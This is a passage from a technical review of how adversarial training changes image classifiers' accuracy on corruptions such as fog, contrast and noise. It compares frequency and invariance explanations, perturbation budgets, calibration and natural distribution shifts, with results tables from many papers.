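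### Evidence that training shifts the frequencies a model uses

On CIFAR-10, with v = 4, the standard model made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained model was far more resistant than the standard model at high frequencies and somewhat less resistant at the very lowest. A model trained with Gaussian noise showed the same pattern.

Yin and colleagues then replaced the single waves with random noise restricted to a band of frequencies, always with the same total length. When the noise was limited to a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the standard model made less than half as many errors as either of the other two models. When the noise was at high frequencies, the other two did much better than the standard model.

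Both experiments measured sensitivity to artificial patterns. A third experiment restricted the information networks could use by training them with a filter in front that either kept only the 225 lowest frequency components in each colour channel (low-pass) or removed 63 components, including the average brightness (high-pass). Neither network was adversarially trained.

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C (%) | Standard | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter |
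|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 96.3 | 92.4 | 93.8 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 81.9 | 88.1 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 69.2 | 78.1 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 90.0 | 92.8 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 74.5 | 53.7 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 60.0 | 36.2 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 87.7 | 47.4 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 91.6 | 62.3 |

Removing fine detail alone produced gains on noise, blur and pixelation and losses on fog and contrast. This is the best evidence for the frequency explanation, because the researchers controlled the cause directly. But the loss on fog was only 8 points with the low-pass filter, compared with 17 with adversarial training, and the filter helped less with shot noise, so adversarial training must be doing more than filtering.

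The high-pass filter lowered accuracy on everything in the table, but much more on noise than on fog. On ImageNet, though, a high-pass filter raised accuracy from 57.2% to 64.6% on fog and from 44.5% to 49.1% on contrast, while a low-pass filter lowered accuracy on both.

Adversarial training probably pushes a model towards broad patterns because fine detail in photographs is useful but weak. Yin and colleagues trained an ImageNet model to over 50% accuracy on pictures reduced to high-frequency detail that people can barely see. An attacker limited to small changes can overwrite such detail, so a model that has to withstand the attack does better to rely on stronger, broader patterns.

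Attacks on the standard CIFAR-10 model had much more high-frequency content than natural pictures do, whereas attacks on the adversarially trained model had a frequency profile like that of natural pictures. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) found a similar but smaller difference on ImageNet. A standard vision transformer relied less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart did, but still relied more on middle frequencies than an adversarially trained transformer did.

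### Where frequency fails to predict the result

If frequency were the full explanation, training on low-frequency noise should help with fog. To test this, Yin and colleagues measured how strongly the fog corruption affects each frequency and generated random noise with the same strengths, which they called fog noise. They then trained a model on pictures with fog noise added and tested it on the fog corruption.

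| Accuracy in fog (%) at severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 96.1 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 90.7 | 74.3 |
| Trained on fog noise | 90.9 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 71.8 | 46.3 |

Accuracy on fog fell at every severity, and by 28 points at the highest. The heat map showed that the training had made the model more resistant to low-frequency waves, as intended, but this did not make it more resistant to fog, which is made up of the same frequencies.

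Yin and colleagues hypothesize that a model can learn to ignore high frequencies without losing much accuracy because photographs have little of their content there. Ignoring low frequencies would hurt it more, and accuracy does fall much faster when a filter removes broad patterns than when it removes fine ones. Training on high-frequency noise therefore has an easy solution that training on low-frequency noise lacks. This hypothesis explains why the training might not help, but it is a weaker explanation for a 28-point loss.

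Another, simpler reason may be that two corruptions can have the same strength at every frequency and still look quite different. Fog noise darkens a region as often as it brightens it, while haze lightens the dark parts of a scene and makes everything fainter.

A later experiment fits this reading. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) fine-tuned a network on images with altered contrast, also a low-frequency change. Accuracy improved on fog, frost and brightness, and error on clean images stayed at 11.8%. Contrast changes affect a scene much as fog does, but fog noise does not. The contrast training also helped with some kinds of noise, which a simple trade-off between low and high frequencies would not predict.

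Saikia and colleagues also trained networks without adversarial attacks, using a penalty that smooths the first layer's output. The penalty reduced errors on noise and blur but increased them on fog, contrast and brightness, which is the usual pattern.

Accuracy on fog and contrast does not always fall. In *FastDINOv2* (2025), adding Gaussian noise to patches of the training pictures raised accuracy slightly on fog (38.4% to 40.2%) and contrast (45.8% to 47.8%). Kireev and colleagues found that ℓ2 adversarial training with a small budget improved accuracy on every corruption type in CIFAR-10-C. So a model can gain resistance to small attacks without getting worse on fog, at least on small pictures.

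The frequency explanation also does poorly as a general theory of robustness. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) compared 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training. They measured each network's frequency bias by its accuracy on filtered images relative to its accuracy on clean ones. No single bias predicted performance across their benchmarks, and, to their surprise, high-frequency bias was associated with better generalisation. But they averaged over corruptions, which could easily hide a trade-off between noise and fog.

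Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, asked 14 people and 76 networks to recognise objects behind noise confined to narrow frequency bands. People were sensitive to noise in a band one octave wide, meaning that its top frequency is double its bottom one. The networks' bands were two to four times as wide, and adversarial training widened them further, which casts doubt on the idea that it simply moves a model towards low frequencies.

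However, Subramanian and colleagues first reduced all the pictures to 20% of their contrast, and Gavrikov and Keuper point out that adversarially trained models do badly on such pictures even without added noise. Some of the apparent widening may therefore be due to weakness at low contrast.

### Pushing a model towards low or high frequencies

Chan, Ong and Tan (2022), in *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, tried to change a model's frequency bias without altering the training pictures. They added a regulariser, a term in the training loss that encourages some property in the model. It acts on the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value, which roughly shows which pixels the prediction depends on.

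They take the Fourier transform of this gradient and call the strength of its i-th frequency M_i, counting from the lowest. For a single row of l frequencies, the low-frequency bias is

B = M₁^α₁ × M₂^α₂ × … × M_l^α_l

The exponents fall in equal steps from +1 at the lowest frequency to −1 at the highest. Strong low frequencies therefore raise B and strong high frequencies lower it. Because the exponents add up to zero, doubling the whole gradient leaves B unchanged. For a picture, they add up the values of B for all rows and columns. The training loss becomes

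L_total = L − λ log B

where L is the ordinary classification loss. A positive λ pushes the model towards low frequencies and a negative λ towards high ones.

They applied the regulariser to standard training and to adversarial training with single-step FGSM at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The negative setting appears below only with FGSM.

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C (%) | Standard | Standard, pushed low | FGSM, pushed high | FGSM | FGSM, pushed low |
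|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 93.1 | 93.1 | 83.2 | 84.8 | 79.9 |
| Fog | 86.2 | 86.6 | 67.2 | 63.0 | 56.6 |
| Contrast | 75.1 | 73.5 | 50.9 | 44.1 | 42.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 48.7 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 69.4 | 76.6 |
| Impulse noise | 56.5 | 58.8 | 57.7 | 64.5 | 71.6 |

With FGSM, the errors change as the frequency explanation predicts. Pushing the model towards low frequencies lowers its error on noise and raises its error on fog and contrast, while pushing it towards high frequencies does the opposite.

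But the FGSM comparison mixes the effect of frequency with that of resistance to attack. The plain FGSM model had suffered catastrophic overfitting and classified only 0.01% of pictures correctly under a stronger attack. Pushing it towards low frequencies raised that figure to 46.3%. Results also varied between training runs, by about 4 points in fog for both the plain model and the one pushed towards high frequencies.

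The standard models make a cleaner comparison because neither resists strong attacks. With the regulariser, their performance rose 5.6 points on Gaussian noise, fell 1.7 points on contrast and hardly changed on fog. This supports a causal link between frequency bias and performance on noise. The evidence that frequency bias itself causes the decline on fog is weaker than the FGSM columns suggest.

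### Excessive invariance

Another explanation is that adversarial training can make a model ignore too much, because it trains the model to give the same answer to all pictures within the budget. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) described networks that ignore changes in a picture's meaning. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) argued in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that training a network to resist small changes can make this worse.

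In the extreme case, a model that assigns every picture to the same class is useless, but no attack can change its answer. More realistically, a digit classifier can resist attack by turning each pixel black or white. But a faint stroke that turns a one into a four for a human reader can vanish when the classifier applies its threshold.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define the failure precisely. Let f(x) be the model's answer for a picture x and O(x) the label a person would give. A changed picture x* exposes excessive invariance if

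f(x*) = f(x), O(x*) ≠ O(x) and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε

An ordinary adversarial example is the reverse case, in which the model's answer changes and the true label doesn't.

The researchers altered handwritten digits to change which digit people saw, and had 40 people judge the results. When changes of at most 0.3 in ℓ∞ made people see a new digit, a standard model agreed with them on 33% of the images, and a model adversarially trained at that budget agreed on none. This sample was small because the attack succeeded on only 21 of 100 digits. Across a wider series of models, larger training budgets tended to produce more of these errors. The extra errors also occurred on changes larger than the training budget, with a model trained at 0.2 doing worse than a standard one on changes of 0.3 or more.

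One model had a proof that it would classify at least 87% of test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4. On 50 digits that a researcher altered by hand within that limit, it agreed with human judges 12% of the time. The proof was valid, but it assumed that changes within the limit never alter a digit's true label.

The same thing may explain fog and contrast, though this is an inference from the results on digits. Suppose a pedestrian's coat differs from the wall behind it by 60 brightness levels. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8 levels, an attacker can change each side of the edge by at most 8, which leaves a difference of at least 44, so the model can learn to use the edge. If fog or low contrast reduces the difference to 12 levels, the edge is faint enough that an attacker could have erased or reversed it during training. Training would therefore discourage the model from relying on such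 faint edges, even though in fog they may be all that shows where the pedestrian is.

Two papers support parts of this argument. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) offers the hypothesis that a picture's contrast helps determine how large a change must be to alter its meaning. It supports this with visual examples from CIFAR-10 and a set of house numbers, in which changes that left high-contrast pictures recognisable made low-contrast ones look like another class. Those changes were larger than the usual budget. *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) found that resistance to attack mostly rose with contrast, including on CIFAR-10, which is consistent with a fixed budget being in effect larger for a faint picture.

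Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, looked for excessive invariance in colour photographs. Their algorithm starts from one picture, say a goose, and moves step by step towards another, say a terrier. At each step it removes the part of the move that would affect the model's confidence in "goose". The final pictures look like a terrier to a person, but the model still labelled them "goose" with high confidence.

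Standard networks had these blind spots too, so adversarial training did not create them. But adversarially trained networks stayed confident over large regions between such pictures, well beyond the perturbation budget used in training. The experiment used constructed pictures and does not show that these blind spots cause errors in fog.

The frequency and invariance explanations could both be correct, since frequency concerns which patterns a model uses and invariance concerns how strong a pattern must be before the model responds. But they lead to different predictions about brightness. Brightening a picture is a low-frequency change that leaves most differences between neighbouring pixels intact, while lowering the contrast shrinks them all. If only frequency mattered, an adversarially trained model should have similar trouble with both changes.

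Figures from Chan and colleagues allow a rough check. The brightness and contrast corruptions have almost the same low-frequency score, 12.0 and 12.1, compared with 3.6 for Gaussian noise. A model adversarially trained with projected gradient descent lost 3 points from its clean accuracy under brightness and 38 under contrast, while the standard model lost 2 and 18. Adversarial training therefore added about 2 points to the loss under brightness and 20 to the loss under contrast. This favours the invariance explanation, although the brightness corruption hurt both models so little that it may not have been a fair test.

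A better test would lower the contrast of the same pictures in small steps and compare models trained with different budgets. If the models have learned to ignore faint edges, those trained with larger budgets should start to fail at higher contrast. The shuttle's engineers could check their own recordings to see how often a pedestrian in light fog differs so little from the background that the training attack could erase the difference.

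## How the size and type of training perturbation change the result

Developers chose the perturbation budget for most of the adversarially trained models compared so far to make them resist attacks. Adversarial training with a much smaller budget raises average accuracy on corrupted images, by a lot on CIFAR-10 and by a little on ImageNet, but it still lowers accuracy on images with fog or low contrast.

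### The dispute over ready-made models

Rusak and colleagues concluded from their ImageNet-C tests that adversarial training can strongly reduce accuracy on common corruptions, whereas Ford and colleagues had found an average gain on CIFAR-10-C. In the 2022 conference version of their paper, Kireev and colleagues still described the literature as lacking consensus. They argued that the negative results came from testing publicly released models without adjusting the perturbation budget.

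Kireev and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, on CIFAR-10 with a range of ℓ∞ perturbation budgets. They used single-step FGSM for the small budgets and ten steps of projected gradient descent at 8/255, because FGSM risks catastrophic overfitting at that budget. The standard model classified 74.5% of corrupted images correctly. Adversarial training raised this to 82.7% with a budget of 1/255 but lowered it to 73.8% with the usual 8/255.

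Kireev and colleagues attribute the decline at larger budgets to the loss of accuracy on clean pictures, which carries over to corrupted ones.

The budget explains only part of the disagreement, because the network and how it was trained also affect whether a given budget helps or hurts on average. The network that Mądry and colleagues released also had a budget of 8/255, yet it averaged about 81% in the earlier tests, several points above the standard models. It was wider and had a different training recipe.

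### Fog and contrast across nine budgets

Kireev and colleagues also trained the ResNet-18 with ℓ2 budgets from 0.01 to 1. The table shows five of the nine settings, where a budget of zero means standard training.

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C (%) | ε = 0 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 59.6 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 86.7 | 77.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
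| Contrast | 76.4 | 72.3 | 63.5 | 50.5 | 44.0 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 74.6 | 78.2 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 73.7 |

Average accuracy across corruptions peaks at an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, a fifth of the usual size, at almost 9 points above standard training. About two thirds of that gain comes from the three noise corruptions. But at the same budget, the error rate on foggy images nearly doubles, from 11.5% to 22.5%.

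Accuracy on fog and contrast drops even at the smallest budget, 0.01, which lets an attacker change a single pixel value by two or three levels out of 255, or many values by a fraction of a level each. The 1.8-point drop on fog at that budget could be chance, since Chan and colleagues saw differences of about 4 points on fog between training runs. But accuracy on both corruptions falls with each of the eight increases in budget, which is unlikely to be chance.

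In the detailed results from Kireev and colleagues, ℓ2 adversarial training makes the model worse on fog, contrast and brightness, and the weather average also falls slightly. They write in the main text that the training helps on each corruption type, but they are referring to the four groups of noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions. The experiment therefore does not show that a model can gain resistance to small attacks without getting worse in fog, although the earlier summary by type suggested that it did.

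The best perturbation budget depends on the corruption. Accuracy is highest with a budget of 0.05 to 0.08 for frost and 0.5 for impulse noise, while for fog, contrast and brightness it is highest without adversarial training. The budget with the highest average accuracy is therefore the best choice only if all 15 corruptions matter equally.

According to the invariance explanation, adversarial training teaches a model to ignore edges that an attacker could erase. If so, larger budgets should reduce accuracy more on low-contrast images, and in the sweep they do. But accuracy on these images falls by more than 10 points even at a budget of 0.05. An attacker who spreads that budget over 100 pixel values can change each by little more than one level, which would rarely erase an edge that a person can see, so something else probably contributes to the loss at small budgets.

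### What a small budget gives up in security

In *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022), Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 at every ℓ∞ budget from 1/255 to 12/255. They measured accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and under attack. Their CIFAR-10-C average covers 19 corruptions, the 15 standard ones and the four meant for tuning.

| Accuracy (%) by training budget | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
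|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under an attack of 8/255 | 7.7 | 19.4 | 36.2 | 48.8 | 52.5 |
| Average of 19 corruptions | 81.8 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 75.5 | 69.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 80.6 | 84.1 | 83.8 | 79.3 | 73.2 |
| Fog | 75.6 | 70.6 | 65.0 | 58.5 | 53.1 |
| Contrast | 59.2 | 53.9 | 48.8 | 42.5 | 39.2 |

The average peaks at 2/255, close to what Kireev and colleagues found. A larger network, WideResNet-28-10, also did best at 2/255 among the budgets tested. Its average fell from 84.0% at 2/255 to 68.5% at 12/255, and its accuracy in fog fell from 74.4% to 52.5%. The table leaves out the standard model because comparison with such a weak model would make adversarial training look better than it is. Its accuracy on clean images was only 85.6%, compared with 95.1% for the standard ResNet-18 of Kireev and colleagues.

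The first row shows that a model trained at 2/255 withstands an attack of 8/255 on fewer than one picture in five, while a model trained at 8/255 withstands it on about half. The engineers can recover the shuttle's lost accuracy in fog just by lowering the training budget if realistic attacks are smaller than 8/255, but not if the security team needs protection against attacks of that size.

RobustBench found that models with higher robust accuracy tend to do better on corruptions. The models in that collection also differ in network and training data, which can raise both scores, so this finding does not contradict the point above.

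Sridhar and colleagues suggest that small budgets work better because they make corruptions less likely to flip the sign of the inputs to the network's last activation function, which sets negative values to zero or close to it. On corrupted pictures, the average of these inputs was further from zero in models trained with smaller budgets. The researchers did not change this average directly to test whether it affects accuracy. Their explanation also doesn't account for why the budget affects accuracy on fog and noise so differently.

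Results differ again on handwritten digits. *CTBENCH* (2024) compares adversarial training with certified training, which aims for a mathematical proof that no permitted change to the input alters the model's answer. In all but a few cases, its models trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 performed much like those trained with 0.1 on the corrupted digits of MNIST-C.

A single budget may also suit some pictures better than others. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) proposes a separate budget for each training picture. Many of the pictures that received small budgets were ambiguous, and a change of 16 levels could make them look like a different class. This fits Addepalli and colleagues' suggestion that a fixed budget is in effect larger for a faint picture. It doesn't show that separate budgets would help in fog.

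### Smaller gains on larger photographs

Kireev and colleagues repeated their experiment on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth ImageNet class at 224 by 224 pixels. Adversarial training with the best ℓ2 budget raised corruption accuracy from 47.5% to 48.4%, a gain of about one point, compared with nine in the original experiment.

The gain came from the more severe corruptions. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.9% at the highest severity but fell from 70.9% to 70.1% at the lowest. On CIFAR-10-C, accuracy rose at both severities. For a vehicle that stops operating in bad weather, accuracy under mild corruption may matter more.

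Kireev and colleagues chose the perturbation budgets based on accuracy on the test corruptions, which could have inflated the results. To check, they chose again using the four tuning corruptions. The choice changed only for ℓ∞ training on ImageNet-100, where test accuracy stayed the same.

Gavrikov and Keuper cover a wider range of budgets on the full ImageNet. Their 48 ResNet-50 networks include ten that differ only in the ℓ2 training budget. The attack in the last row is weak, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5/255.

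| Accuracy (%) by ℓ2 training budget | 0 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 75.8 | 75.8 | 74.1 | 70.4 | 62.8 | 56.1 |
| Average of 19 corruptions | 40.9 | 42.1 | 42.0 | 38.8 | 34.6 | 30.7 |
| Under the weak attack | 18.9 | 40.1 | 61.2 | 64.4 | 59.5 | 53.6 |

Small budgets again raise accuracy on corrupted pictures by about one point, while the largest budget lowers it by 10 points. Rusak and colleagues found losses of the same size in their two ready-made networks. This supports the claim that the budget caused much of the loss, although those networks also differed from the standard ones in other ways.

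These ℓ2 budgets are not directly comparable with those on CIFAR-10, because a 224-by-224 image has 49 times as many pixel values and the same total change is spread more thinly. Per pixel value, a budget of 3 here corresponds to about 0.43 on CIFAR-10. A budget of about 0.43 still raised the average by 5 points on CIFAR-10, while a budget of 3 lowers it by 6 here. Results on small images therefore make adversarial training look more useful against corruptions than it is on photographs of ordinary size.

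Neither ImageNet sweep gives separate results for fog. Both used ResNets, so they also don't show whether the large vision transformer that did badly on fog and contrast in the captioning tests would have done better if trained with a smaller perturbation budget.

### ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training compared

In the experiments of Kireev and colleagues, ℓ2 training did slightly better than ℓ∞ training when each had its best budget.

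| Corruption accuracy (%) | Standard | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, ResNet-18 | 74.6 | 82.7 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-10-C, WideResNet-28-10 | 75.6 | 84.8 | 85.5 |
| ImageNet-100-C, ResNet-18 | 47.5 | 47.7 | 48.4 |

The difference is 0.7 points each time, which is small but probably not due to chance. In the researchers' three training runs of a related method, which measures changes by perceptual similarity, the average varied by only about 0.2 points.

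*Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training* (2021) reports the opposite order for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10-C, with accuracy of 73.8% after ℓ∞ training, 71.0% after ℓ2 training and 57.8% after standard training. The two adversarially trained models may not have had equally strong budgets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the norm. The paper concludes that adversarial training improves performance on unfamiliar data, but accuracy on fog fell from 67.0% to 51.1% with ℓ2 and 41.0% with ℓ∞. Accuracy on contrast fell from 36.8% to 19.5% with ℓ2 and 16.1% with ℓ∞. Gains on noise outweighed these losses in the average.

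The choice of norm matters more for some natural shifts than for simulated corruptions. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that ℓ2 training made models rely on backgrounds more than ℓ∞ training did. A small advantage on simulated corruptions is therefore not enough reason to prefer ℓ2.

### How a small budget affects much larger changes

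The corruptions in CIFAR-10-C are far larger than the best training budget, an ℓ2 distance of 0.1. Kireev and colleagues measured average ℓ2 distances of 2.2 to 5.3 for Gaussian noise and 2.8 to 10.2 for fog, depending on severity.

The flat-boundary formula shows why such a small budget can matter for noise. If training moves the nearest error from a distance of 0.1 to 0.2, the error rate in Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 falls from about 16% to about 2%. Resistance to attack does not extend far beyond the training budget because an attacker, unlike random noise, moves the input straight toward the boundary.

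Kireev and colleagues think a similar mechanism may explain the gains on other corruptions, but they acknowledge that those are more complex than Gaussian noise. Distance alone doesn't predict how much harm a corruption does. At the highest severity, brightness moves a picture further than fog does (13.0 against 10.2) but does much less harm.

### Training on random noise instead

Gaussian augmentation, which adds random noise to the training pictures, is the obvious alternative for making a model tolerate noise. It differs from adversarial training in which changes it covers. In a picture with n values, noise of standard deviation σ almost always has a length close to σ√n, so the two methods minimise roughly these quantities:

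Gaussian augmentation: the average of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖₂ = σ√n

Adversarial training: the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

The first covers only changes of one length, which lie on the surface of a sphere around the picture. It doesn't directly control the loss inside the sphere, which contains the clean picture at its centre and pictures with fainter noise. The second covers both the surface and the interior.

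Kireev and colleagues measured models' loss on 1,000 test images with different amounts of added noise. A model trained only on images with noise of σ = 0.05 had its lowest loss just below that noise level and a higher loss on both cleaner and noisier images. They call this σ-overfitting, and the adversarially trained model did not show it.

Leaving half of each training batch clean reduces overfitting. With the best noise level for each scheme, this raised accuracy from 80.5% to 85.0% on CIFAR-10-C and from 46.7% to 55.2% on ImageNet-100-C, where the lower figure was below the standard model's accuracy. Some overfitting remained on ImageNet-100, where the loss was higher at σ = 0.2 than at 0.45. Adversarial training did not similarly benefit from mixing in clean images.

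Gaussian augmentation that leaves half the images clean scores higher than ℓ2 adversarial training on both benchmarks (85.0% against 83.4%, and 55.2% against 48.4%). Kireev and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair because the benchmarks include Gaussian noise and similar types of noise. Without the three noise corruptions, both methods score about 84% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 80% for the standard model. Gaussian augmentation does slightly better on fog (78.7% against 77.5%) and contrast (66.3% against 63.5%), but both methods score well below standard training on these two corruptions.

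Rusak and colleagues had already found that noise training works well on ImageNet if half the pictures stay clean and σ is well chosen. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 with σ = 0.5 raised its average accuracy on non-noise corruptions from 42.3% to 47.1% and hardly changed its clean accuracy. None of the adversarial budgets that Gavrikov and Keuper tested on the same architecture produced a gain close to this, even with noise included in the average. A team concerned only with corruptions would do better to try noise training first, though it protects much less against attacks than adversarial training does.

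The benefit may not extend to every network. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a pretrained vision transformer on images with added noise or blur improved accuracy on similar corruptions but not on other types of corruption. The paper calls this training "adversarial", although it involves no attack.

### Calibration on corrupted pictures

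A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 90% of predictions with 90% confidence should be correct. Expected calibration error measures the mismatch by sorting predictions into confidence bands and finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band. It is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each band.

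Kireev and colleagues measured this error before and after temperature rescaling, which adjusts a model's confidence by a single factor without changing its predicted classes. They chose the factor using clean images.

| Expected calibration error (%) | Standard | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 2.9 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 16.6 | 10.8 | 10.5 |
| CIFAR-10-C, rescaled | 11.3 | 6.5 | 5.8 |
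| ImageNet-100-C | 10.0 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ImageNet-100-C, rescaled | 6.4 | 10.9 | 6.5 |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training makes calibration slightly worse on clean images and much better on corrupted ones. According to the paper's abstract, it improves calibration on corruptions, but the ImageNet-100 results give little support for this, since ℓ∞ training makes calibration worse there and the small advantage of ℓ2 training disappears after rescaling.

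On CIFAR-10-C, calibration error tends to keep falling as the training perturbations get larger, even after accuracy has started to drop. Kireev and colleagues point out that a model which gives every class the same probability is perfectly calibrated but useless. So a low calibration error doesn't make up for lost accuracy.

Calibration would matter to the shuttle company if the vehicle slowed down whenever its model was unsure. But these calibration errors are averages over 15 corruptions, so a model with a low average error could still be overconfident in fog. Before relying on such a rule, the engineers would need to compare the retrained model's confidence with its accuracy on their own recordings of light fog.

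## New datasets, video frames and changed backgrounds

If the shuttle company extends its route into another district, the camera will record changes that no simulated corruption imitates, such as different buildings and street furniture, and pedestrians in front of unfamiliar backgrounds. Researchers study shifts like these with newly collected photographs, video, and pictures with swapped backgrounds. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on most of these tests, but it also lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, so it is hard to tell how much of the loss comes from the new conditions.

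### Effective and relative robustness

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) argue that a comparison of models' robustness must take into account their accuracy on ordinary test pictures. In their example, one model's accuracy falls from 80% on ordinary pictures to 75% on new ones, while another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is slightly more accurate on the new pictures, but its accuracy dropped by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and defined two measures of robustness.

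Let acc₁(f) be the accuracy of a model f on the ordinary test set and acc₂(f) its accuracy on the shifted one. Let β(x) be the accuracy on the shifted set that one would expect from a standard model with ordinary accuracy x. The researchers estimated β by fitting a line to the results of their 78 standard models, on a scale that stretches the differences near 0% and 100%. The effective robustness of f is

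ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

and the relative robustness of f′, the model that results from applying some intervention to f, is

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

Suppose standard models with 80% ordinary accuracy typically score 70% on the shifted set, and those with 70% typically score 57%. A company adversarially trains a typical model, and its ordinary accuracy falls from 80% to 70% while its accuracy on the shifted set falls from 70% to 62%. Its effective robustness is 62 − 57 = +5 points, because it does better on the shifted set than a typical standard model with the same ordinary accuracy. Its relative robustness is 62 − 70 = −8 points, because it does worse there than the original model. Taori and colleagues therefore consider an intervention useful only if both numbers are positive.

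### Neighbouring video frames

Something similar happens with video. ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust are two sets of short clips, each with a central "anchor" frame and up to 20 neighbouring frames that look much the same to a person. Here acc₁ is accuracy on the anchor frames, and acc₂ is the share of clips in which the model classifies every frame correctly. The differences between frames are small, like those an attacker makes, but they come from real movement.

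Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7% on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9% on YTBB-Robust, so they were more stable from frame to frame than their anchor accuracy would predict. But for ResNet-50, the average relative robustness on the same datasets was −8.5% and −0.7%, which means the standard ResNet-50 classified more clips correctly.

These two pairs of averages cover different models, since the effective robustness figures include every adversarially trained network in the collection. For ResNet-50 alone, average effective robustness was 4.3% and 3.9%. The definitions then show where the loss came from, because they imply

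τ(f′) = ρ(f′) − ρ(f) − [β(acc₁(f)) − β(acc₁(f′))]

The bracketed term is the drop expected from the lower accuracy on anchor frames alone. If the standard ResNet-50 lies on the trend line, ρ(f) is zero and the bracketed term is about 12.8 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.6 on YTBB-Robust. Better stability between frames made up for about a third of the expected drop on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and most of it on YTBB-Robust.

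A vehicle that combines detections over several frames can tolerate an isolated miss, but it can't detect a pedestrian that its model misses in every frame. The video score counts either as one failed clip. The shuttle's engineers would do better to count how often the model misses a pedestrian for long enough to delay braking.

Models that were more stable between video frames also tended to do worse in fog. Among the non-standard models, Taori and colleagues found that effective robustness on the two video sets correlated strongly with effective robustness to attack (0.84 and 0.70), but negatively with effective robustness to simulated fog (−0.56 to −0.64) and contrast (−0.50 to −0.61). Adversarially trained models probably account for much of this pattern, since they do well against attacks and badly on fog and contrast.

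### New photographs of familiar classes

ImageNetV2 is a new test set collected by repeating the procedure used for the original ImageNet test set. Standard models all score lower on it, and their accuracy on the original set predicts the new score almost perfectly. Adversarial training barely raises a model's effective robustness, which is its accuracy on the new set beyond what its original accuracy predicts. A ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 had an effective robustness of 0.5 points, and one trained with 8/255 had 1.4. Across the models tested, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had essentially no correlation with robustness to attack (−0.05) and only a weak one with average robustness to simulated corruptions (0.24).

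The one apparent exception among the new collections was YTBB-Robust's anchor frames, treated as still photographs. Two adversarially trained ResNet-50s each had an effective robustness of 6.4 points on them. But the trend line fits this set less well than the others, partly because its classes match ImageNet's poorly, and most adversarially trained ResNet-50s still scored below the standard ResNet-50.

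*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) compared standard and adversarially trained versions of the same architectures, mostly with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Its benchmark, ARES-Bench, includes three harder collections. ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects, taken in people's homes with random viewpoints, rotations and backgrounds. ImageNet-A contains web photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. In the table, ConvNext is a modern convolutional network, and ViT and Swin are transformers.

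| Accuracy (%), standard → adversarially trained | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9 → 66.1 | 63.3 → 53.0 | 17.9 → 9.1 | 0.1 → 2.6 | 35.4 → 40.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.2 → 72.4 | 66.9 → 60.0 | 20.0 → 13.0 | 6.4 → 5.4 | 40.5 → 47.2 |
| ConvNext-L | 84.3 → 78.1 | 74.2 → 66.2 | 27.1 → 17.7 | 41.3 → 14.1 | 53.5 → 59.4 |
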